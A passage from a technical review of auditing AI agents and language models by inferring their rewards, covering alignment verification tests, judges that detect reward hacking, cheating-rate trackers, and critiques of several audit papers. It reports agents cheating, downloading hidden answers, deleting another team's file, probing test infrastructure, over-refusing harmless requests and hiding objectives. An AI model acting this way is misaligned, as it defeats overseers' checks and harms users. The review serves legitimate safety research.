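2. For each sampled reward Rᵢ, compute the policy's loss, Zᵢ = V*(Rᵢ) − V^π(Rᵢ).
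3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th loss, where k is Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here α is the chosen quantile, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Their settings left about 495 samples, so for the 95% quantile they would report the 478th loss instead of the 471st. The extra seven places allow for the limited number of samples. The 95% confidence covers only this sampling error, not errors from a wrong β or a missing feature.

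In tests on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, the method's bound on the 95% quantile exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. It was a valid upper bound in 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical bound exceeded the true loss by 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. The earlier bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new one was with a single demonstration.

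When the demonstrator made a random move 20% of the time, values of β between 1 and 10 gave reliable bounds, but at β = 50 the bound was often below the true loss. Brown and Niekum used only a uniform prior. They also deleted repeated state–action pairs from the data, so the inference did not use how often the agent made each choice.

An experiment in a driving simulator ranked three policies using one demonstration of safe driving. The first policy avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Their bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which ranked them correctly. A worst-case bound based only on feature totals ranked the safe policy last, because its lane use differed most from the demonstrator's.

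If the developers can demonstrate what they want but can't write it down, an auditor can infer a posterior over rewards from their demonstrations and use the method to bound the agent's loss under it. With a posterior over the agent's own reward, the auditor can instead bound how much the agent could gain by departing from the intended policy.

### A short test that an aligned agent must pass

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask whether a tester can confirm that an agent is aligned without working out its exact reward. They call a policy ε-aligned if, in every state, its value under the intended reward is within ε of the best possible value, and exactly aligned if this holds with ε equal to zero.

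The test starts from the intended reward. For every state s, the tester pairs each optimal action a with each worse action b and computes the difference in successor features, ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b), under a policy that is optimal for the intended reward. These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ. If the agent's reward weights w satisfy Δw > 0, every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal under the intended reward. The strict inequality excludes the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Many rows are redundant, and removing them leaves a short test.

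For the cleaning robot, Δ has two rows, (1, 1) for cleaning over doing nothing and (1, −1) for cleaning the floor over wiping the sensor. The robot passes if w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ are both positive. An auditor who can't read the weights can compute the posterior probability of a pass. That probability was about 50% after the first 20 choices and 1.6% after all 30.

The guarantee assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, that its reward is a weighted sum of features known to the tester, and that the tester can ask about its weights, rewards, values or preferences between trajectories. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only observe actions, because an agent that acts correctly once may act differently next time. For this case, Brown and colleagues offer heuristics for choosing informative states in which the tester checks the agent's action, but some misaligned agents can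 pass these checks.

In a grid where the agent should reach a goal by a short path without entering water, two preference questions were enough: whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and whether it prefers walking to entering water. In a driving simulator with a simulated human, one test with only six questions classified every candidate reward correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

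They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify ε-alignment across all environments with the same states and intended reward. The tester must be able to build any environment and read the agent's whole optimal policy in each. Amin and Singh's procedure for finding the reward itself needs more environments as the number of states grows.

These proofs don't cover the case where developers train the agent on a fixed test's questions, or the agent recognises them. A pass then shows only that the agent can give the expected answers.

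### What the record must contain

All these calculations assume that the auditor can measure the features correctly. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can recognise reward hacking from an agent's trajectory. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task. The test sampled trajectories with and without reward hacking from 26 tasks, apparently 40 of each kind. The model saw the task description, the trajectory and the outcome, but not the host computer's logs, the files that reached the grader or where the score came from.

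The judge was right in 36.4% of trials, with three trials per trajectory. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the reward-hacking runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory doesn't carry enough signal. But there were equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would have been right half the time. The judge did worse than that, so the way the runs looked seems to have misled it.

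With evidence from the infrastructure, the full system was 96% accurate on the 87.5% of runs for which it gave a verdict. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier accuracy, because the runs were different and were sorted into three classes instead of two. One pair of runs shows why the extra evidence helps. One agent worked out from the data which billing records belonged to the same customer, as the task required, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and copied them. Both got full marks, and neither submitted file showed how the agent had produced it.

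An unreliable judge can reverse the sign of an inferred weight. Suppose an agent chooses between an honest and a cheating solution, and its weight on cheating is 2, so it cheats 88% of the time. The auditor uses this judge to fill in the feature "cheated", with the error rates above applying independently to each solution. The judge labels honest solutions as cheating more often than it labels cheating ones that way. With unlimited data, the fitted weight is therefore about −0.8, and the auditor would report that the agent avoids cheating.

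Features should come from records of what happened, such as network requests, file changes and the inputs to the grader. If a feature requires judgement, the auditor needs to measure the judge's error rates on labelled runs and include them in the likelihood.

### Counting bad acts instead

An auditor can also count how often an agent misbehaves. In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

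Counting the runs in which an agent cheated requires a definition of cheating and a reliable way to detect it, but no prior, no β and no assumption that the agent has a reward. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on a cybersecurity benchmark, while earlier audits of such runs had found it in 3.4% of successes and 0.3% of all logs. Differences in models, prompts and methods of reading the logs may all have contributed to the gap.

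A count of how often a model cheats applies only to situations like those tested. Cawley (2026) reports Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which extends them to higher stakes. This assumes that whatever drives the cheating in the tests will also operate when more is at risk. In Kouremetis's study, telling models not to cheat and threatening them with failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Nobody could have predicted either change from the first count alone.

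An inferred reward can support such predictions if it is correct. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that should prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but actually prefers A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent always chooses it, so an auditor counting bad acts would find none. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the worst outcome. An auditor who had inferred the agent's full preference order from choices between B and C could have predicted this.

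The auditor can combine the two approaches by reporting the count for the situations tested and using the inferred reward only to predict behaviour in new ones. If the reward predicts behaviour in held-out situations no better than the overall rate of bad acts does, the auditor should leave it out of the finding.

### What a finding should state

A reader can't judge the statement "the robot values its sensor more than clean floors" without knowing how the auditor reached it. The finding should list the features, their units and how the auditor measured them, because an unlisted feature could explain the same choices. It should give the prior, the assumed model of choice, and the value of β or how the auditor estimated it. It should also describe the environments, give the number of choices observed in each, and say which combinations of weights those choices left undetermined. It should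 give predicted and observed frequencies of held-out behaviour for each kind of situation.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the calculation with other priors. For the cleaning robot's 30 choices, the Laplace approximation gives these results:

| Prior standard deviation of each weight | Probability that the sensor weight is larger | Chance of wiping the sensor instead of cleaning three floors | Expected loss, in floors |
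|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 98% | 76% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 2.3 |

The comparison between the weights hardly changes across the three priors, so the auditor can report it with little concern about the prior. The predicted chance of wiping the sensor depends more on the prior, because a narrow prior pulls both weights towards zero and makes the robot look less decisive. The auditor should report that prediction under all three priors, or offer the robot the choice a few dozen times and count how often it wipes the sensor.

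## Audits of language models by reward inference

Researchers who audit language models by reward inference treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, which avoids any planning. They compare the model before alignment training (the baseline) with the model after it (the aligned model), and look for a reward that explains how training changed the responses.

### From two models to a reward

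RLHF usually rewards a model for good responses and penalises it for moving away from the baseline. For a prompt x, let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the baseline gives response y, and π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives it. Training maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E averages over the model's own responses and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the same responses. Here β is the weight on the penalty. It works in the opposite direction to the rationality parameter, because a larger β keeps the model closer to the baseline.

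To find the best π, define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for R turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. If training reached it, then

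R(x, y) = β log(aligned probability / baseline probability) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the first formula as Bayes' rule, with the baseline as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood. If the baseline gave every response the same probability, the formula would reduce to Boltzmann choice with a rationality parameter of 1/β.

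Suppose users ask a chatbot for feedback on their essays. The baseline model criticises honestly 90% of the time and flatters 10%. After training, it criticises 60% of the time and flatters 40%. The log ratio is log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for criticism and log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for flattery, so with β = 0.1 the reward for flattery is 0.18 higher than the reward for criticism. An auditor who looked only at the trained model would see that it usually criticises, and might wrongly conclude that training had favoured criticism.

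The comparison also cannot reveal a tendency that the model had before training, because the inferred reward describes only the change that training made. If the baseline had already flattered users 40% of the time and training had left this unchanged, both log ratios would be zero.

### What the log ratio leaves open

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that an auditor who knows both models' probabilities and β exactly can determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and so can calculate the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. Without β, the scale of the reward is also unknown.

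The relation holds only for responses that the baseline could give. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the baseline gives every output a nonzero probability, which is usually true of language models in principle. But a response with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear in the auditor's sample.

The auditor also needs the baseline model that the developers used when they penalised departures during training. With a different baseline, the inferred reward will include the differences between the two models. If training stopped short of the optimum, the formula gives a reward for which the finished model would be optimal, which may not be the reward the developers used.

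The reward β log(π/π₀) exactly explains any change that training makes to the model's probabilities, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner explains any policy. The relation is testable only when the auditor restricts the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features.

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities for a response can compute their log ratio without fitting anything. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same link between policies and rewards to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. But each log ratio is a single number for a whole response, so the auditor still has to relate the ratios to features of the responses to find out which properties training favoured.

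### Guessing which model wrote a response

Often the auditor has only samples of text. Suppose they have two responses to the same prompt, one from each model, in random order. The probability that y₁ came from the aligned model is

π(y₁)π₀(y₂) / [π(y₁)π₀(y₂) + π₀(y₁)π(y₂)].

If the aligned model is optimal, substituting the formula for π* makes the baseline probabilities and Z(x) cancel, leaving

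exp(R(y₁)/β) / [exp(R(y₁)/β) + exp(R(y₂)/β)].

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Neither language model compared the two responses, so the aligned one is "preferred" only figuratively. But the formula correctly predicts which model wrote which response, and Beigi and colleagues prove a version of it for one aligned response mixed with several baseline responses.

Even choosing by the true reward will therefore often give the wrong response. In the essay example, the two models give different kinds of feedback in 42% of pairs. Choosing by the reward gives the right response in 36% of all pairs and the wrong one in 6%. The other 58% can only be guessed, and half of those guesses will be right on average, so the overall accuracy is 36% + 29% = 65%. Where the true reward is available, an auditor should compare the accuracy of an inferred reward with that of the true reward, not with 100%.

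### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues published the main Bayesian study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained the aligned models themselves, so they knew the true reward. For the toxicity audit, the reward was an existing classifier's score, which was higher for less toxic text. They started with six small models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and later added Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the six small models produced toxic continuations for 12% to 26% of a fixed set of high-risk prompts. Training cut that share to about 2% or less in most cases.

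They then collected a continuation of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from each version of the model for each prompt. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the averaged, frozen embeddings of the response. They used a Bradley–Terry likelihood, a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and a factorised Gaussian as the approximate posterior. They divided the pairs into five equal batches and used the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

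They also audited models trained for helpfulness, using an existing reward model as the true reward. The table gives results for two sizes of Llama model.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUC for single responses | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior covariance | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

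The AUC is the probability that the inferred reward is higher for a randomly chosen good response than for a randomly chosen bad one, so an AUC of 0.5 equals chance.

Pairwise accuracy is hard to judge because Bou and colleagues don't report how often the true reward identifies the aligned response. A rough calculation suggests that telling toxic responses from non-toxic ones would not be enough to reach 75%. If the baseline gave toxic responses 26% of the time and the aligned model never did, a perfect yes-or-no test of toxicity would identify the aligned response in 26% of pairs and, by guessing, in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 63%. Unless the researchers selected the pairs, the inferred reward must also depend on finer differences in toxicity or on other changes from training, perhaps in style.

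The inferred reward depends only on the response, which is reasonable for toxicity. Helpfulness also depends on the question, since a good answer to one question can be useless for another. This may be why the helpfulness results are weaker and barely improve with the larger model.

Bou and colleagues describe the predictions as well calibrated, but their reported Brier score of 0.053 is inconsistent with their accuracy of 75.2%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This squared difference is at least 0.25 for every wrongly ordered pair, so an accuracy of 75.2% implies a score of at least 0.062. They rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration, which could explain the mismatch, but in that case the score doesn't describe the posterior's own predictions.

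### Planted markers

In another experiment, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested which signals could identify the affected outputs. A toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than guessing. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.70 for the mean inferred reward and 0.86 to 0.88 for the posterior variance of the reward. They conclude that the full posterior exposes shortcuts that an output classifier misses.

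The formula for the variance suggests a simpler explanation. With a factorised posterior, the variance of a response's reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + … + σ_d²φ_d²,

where σᵢ is the posterior standard deviation of weight i. They standardised the features, so each φᵢ measures how far the response is from the training average. If the σᵢ are similar, the sum is little more than a squared distance from typical training text. Their own results support this, since the variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of that distance.

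The variance is therefore a good detector of unusual text, which an auditor can use to see where not to trust the inferred reward. But it would flag unusual text whatever the aligned model's objective was. A fair comparison would be with a distance measure that involves no reward inference, rather than with a toxicity classifier that wasn't designed to find keywords. The keywords also weren't used in training the audited model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find a shortcut that a model has learned.

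### Whether five rounds removed the ambiguity

The study claims that updating in rounds effectively eliminates the ambiguity about the reward. Its evidence is a comparison on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Typical standard deviation of a weight | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC for single responses | 0.795 | 0.832 |

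For a factorised Gaussian, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances. This model has 2,048 weights, one for each number in its embeddings, so dividing the log-determinant by 2,048, exponentiating and taking the square root gives the typical standard deviation in the second row. The large change in the log-determinant corresponds to a fall of about 16% in each weight's standard deviation. The same conversion gives a typical standard deviation of 0.85 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 4,096 weights, and 0.80 for the smaller model. This reverses Bou and colleagues' claim that the larger model's reward is easier to identify, which they inferred from its lower log-determinant.

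Dividing the data into rounds cannot reduce ambiguity by itself. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after five batches is

P(w) × P(D₁ | w) × P(D₂ | w) × … × P(D₅ | w), up to a constant,

which is also the posterior after one batch containing all the data. The difference between the columns must come from something else.

The drop in the log-determinant is most likely due to the amount of data. The paper doesn't state whether the single round used all the pairs or only a fifth of them. Suppose it used a fifth, and the prior standard deviation was 1. A standard deviation of 0.95 corresponds to a precision (one divided by the variance) of about 1.10, of which 1 came from the prior and 0.10 from the data. Five times as much data would contribute 0.50, for a total precision of 1.50. The log-determinant would then be about −830, which would account for most of the drop to −897.

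If both fits used the same pairs, the optimiser may explain the difference between them. Each round ran for 3,000 steps, so the five-round fit had 15,000 steps to converge and the single-round fit had only 3,000. If a fit stops before it converges, its standard deviations can depend partly on where the optimiser started.

The factorised approximation makes both posteriors look too certain, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. When the log likelihood is close to quadratic, each batch adds its curvature to the precision of each weight, and the total is the same however the auditor divides the data. Dividing the data does affect the posterior's centre, because the approximation discards the correlations between weights after each round, so the next round starts from a prior that misrepresents what the earlier data showed.

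Even an exact log-determinant can fall while the ambiguity remains. For the cleaning robot's ordinary choices, in which floor and sensor always went together, it falls from 2.8 under the prior to −0.1 after 20 choices and −4.5 after 2,000. With a factorised Gaussian, it falls to −10.4. Yet the difference between the two weights is as uncertain after 2,000 choices as it was at the start. The log-determinant combines the uncertainty in all directions, so a sharp fall in one direction can hide the absence of any fall in another.

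Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline with the mean inferred reward, which gives some independent evidence. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" and "Mcument?)". From the second round on, the text was fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward.

This shows that later rewards were more useful for training, and that a reward can distinguish between pairs of responses reasonably well but fail badly when a model optimises it. It doesn't show that a narrower posterior caused the improvement, because retraining used only the posterior's centre, not its width. A better estimate of the centre, from more data or more optimisation steps, would have the same effect.

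An auditor could settle most of this with one more experiment that fits all the pairs in a single batch, runs the optimiser until it converges, and uses a full covariance matrix. With 2,048 weights, the matrix has about 4.2 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The auditor could then count the directions in which the posterior is still as wide as the prior. If there are many, the ambiguity remains, whatever the log-determinant is.

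### Maximum-margin inference on small models

The Alignment Auditor built on *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They audited Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters after training them to be less toxic. They used maximum-margin inference, which looks for a single reward that separates the aligned model's responses from the baseline's by the widest possible margin. Their loss function penalises a wrongly ordered pair twice as heavily as it rewards a correctly ordered one.

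The inferred rewards classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, slightly better than the classifier that had served as the true reward. This higher accuracy is a warning sign in an audit, because the auditor wants to recover the reward that shaped the model, including its mistakes, and a reward that agrees better with human labels can't be an exact copy.

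The labels may have helped directly, because the fitting procedure drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences. The larger model gave the more accurate reward even though training changed its behaviour less. On one set of prompts, training cut the larger model's rate of toxic responses from 23.7% to 22.2%, and the smaller model's from 12.4% to 6.7%. Behaviour did matter to some extent, since a badly trained version of the smaller model gave a reward that was right only half the time.

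Retraining with the inferred reward gave toxicity rates of 6.2% and 22.3%, close to the originals. The evidence is weak for the larger model because the original training had made little difference.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but gave it very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Adding a constant to every score turns a penalty for toxicity into a reward for harmlessness without changing any comparison between responses, so an auditor can't learn anything about the model from differences of this kind. The researchers nevertheless regard the variety as useful, because each version could reflect a different human preference. The 60 snapshots also come from one optimisation run and are not samples from a posterior, so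 an auditor can't estimate probabilities by counting them.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, focuses the fit on pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. It reports better results than earlier methods on detoxified models. Focusing on difficult pairs should help find what a first fit missed, but it also gives more influence to pairs that no reward could order reliably.

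### A scorecard for reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network of about 98 million parameters. For each prompt, they gave the network one response from the aligned model and four from the baseline, and trained it to score the aligned model's response highest. In each of five experiments, they trained Llama-2-7B on a different known reward model, then tried to recover that reward model from 50,000 sets of responses.

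The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every experiment, but the detailed results are a little lower. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, averaging about 0.87, and only one of the five reward models reached 0.89. The inferred and true rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons. Models retrained on the inferred rewards were hard to tell from the originals, and GPT-4 preferred their responses in 46% to 49% of comparisons. These five reward models cover more of what chatbot developers want than a toxicity score does, so this is the stronger evidence that behaviour can reveal a training reward. However, the method gives a single reward with no measure of uncertainty.

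To make the reward network readable, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last step is a weighted sum, so the reward splits into one contribution per feature, and the list of these contributions is the scorecard. They name each feature by having GPT-4o summarise the texts that activate it most.

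To find reward hacking, the researchers start with responses that earned a high reward in an unwanted way. They flag features whose average contribution to these responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The combined contribution of the flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original reward and simple rules such as length. When they retrained an over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

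The scorecard needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to find, so an auditor can use it to break down a known problem but not to discover an unsuspected one. The features also come from the auditor's reward network, so they show how that network recognises long-winded answers. The audited model may represent such answers quite differently or not at all.

### Rewards with named features

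Named features would make an inferred reward easier to report than 2,048 embedding coordinates. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses a language model to propose such features. The language model reads responses from successive checkpoints of a model in training and describes how they are changing. The method keeps the description that best explains the part of the reward not yet accounted for, then repeats the search. The resulting weighted combinations of descriptions captured over 90% of the behaviour of several public reward models. In one case study, the method revealed that training was making a model more permissive about illegal acts.

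This method requires the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, so it explains a known training signal and doesn't infer one from behaviour. An auditor who has only the two models could still use the proposals as a list of features and infer the weights from pairs of responses.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, show that a readable reward that separates two sources well may still be a poor guide to quality. Their reward used eight measured properties, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, to distinguish GPT-5.1's responses from those of a smaller model. The AUC was 0.83 for responses written for adults and 0.91 for those for children. But when they used the same reward to pick the best of 16 responses from the smaller model, the chosen response beat a random one in only 58% of decided comparisons. They suggest that the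 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much. The features that separate two models may also differ from those that separate good and bad responses by the same model.

They aimed to train models, not to audit them. So did Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. They adapt AVRIL to text by giving each partial sentence a mean reward and a standard deviation, and fit it to example responses or to pairs of responses that people have judged. The posterior therefore describes what people want from a model, not what a trained model pursues.

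### What nobody has tested yet

In all the audits described here, the researchers chose the true reward. Accuracy can't be measured directly without knowing the true reward, but knowing it also meant that the researchers knew which features and prompts to use. Auditors in a real audit would start without knowing what to look for. Choosing features was particularly easy in the toxicity studies, because toxicity is largely a property of the words in a response, which embeddings capture well.

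The auditors also had the baseline model to compare against. A company can make this comparison with its own models, but an outsider testing a commercial chatbot usually can't. The largest audited model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

No published study appears to have used reward inference to audit a language model with a deliberately hidden objective, although suitable test models exist. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with implanted behaviours, including some trained not to confess when questioned, and uses them to compare other auditing tools. It also describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a reward-hacking objective that researchers had hidden in a model.

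A hidden objective would be a much harder test than toxicity. If a model acts on it in one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 50,000 pairs will contain about five examples, which would have almost no effect on the fitted weights. On the other prompts, the log ratio would reflect only the ordinary effects of training. The auditor would first have to find prompts that bring out the behaviour, and by then would already know most of what the reward could reveal.

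No one appears to have used the method to audit a long-running language-model agent either. Sapora and colleagues also inferred reward programs for multi-step tasks on Android phones, but they used expert demonstrations of known tasks. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) starts from recorded runs of language-model agents, simplifies them to an MDP with a limited number of states and actions, and learns a reward from a ranking of the runs. Because the reward is meant to help improve the agents, it describes what makes a run successful, not what the agents were trying to achieve.

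Treating a whole run as one response would not work well, because averaging the embeddings over 1,000 steps gives a single harmful step only a thousandth of the weight. Treating each step as a separate action brings back the difficulties of sequential behaviour, because the log ratio for a step then measures how much better the action is than the agent's prospects in that state, taking into account everything the agent expects to happen later. To recover a reward from this, the auditor needs a model of the environment and has to deal with potential shaping again.
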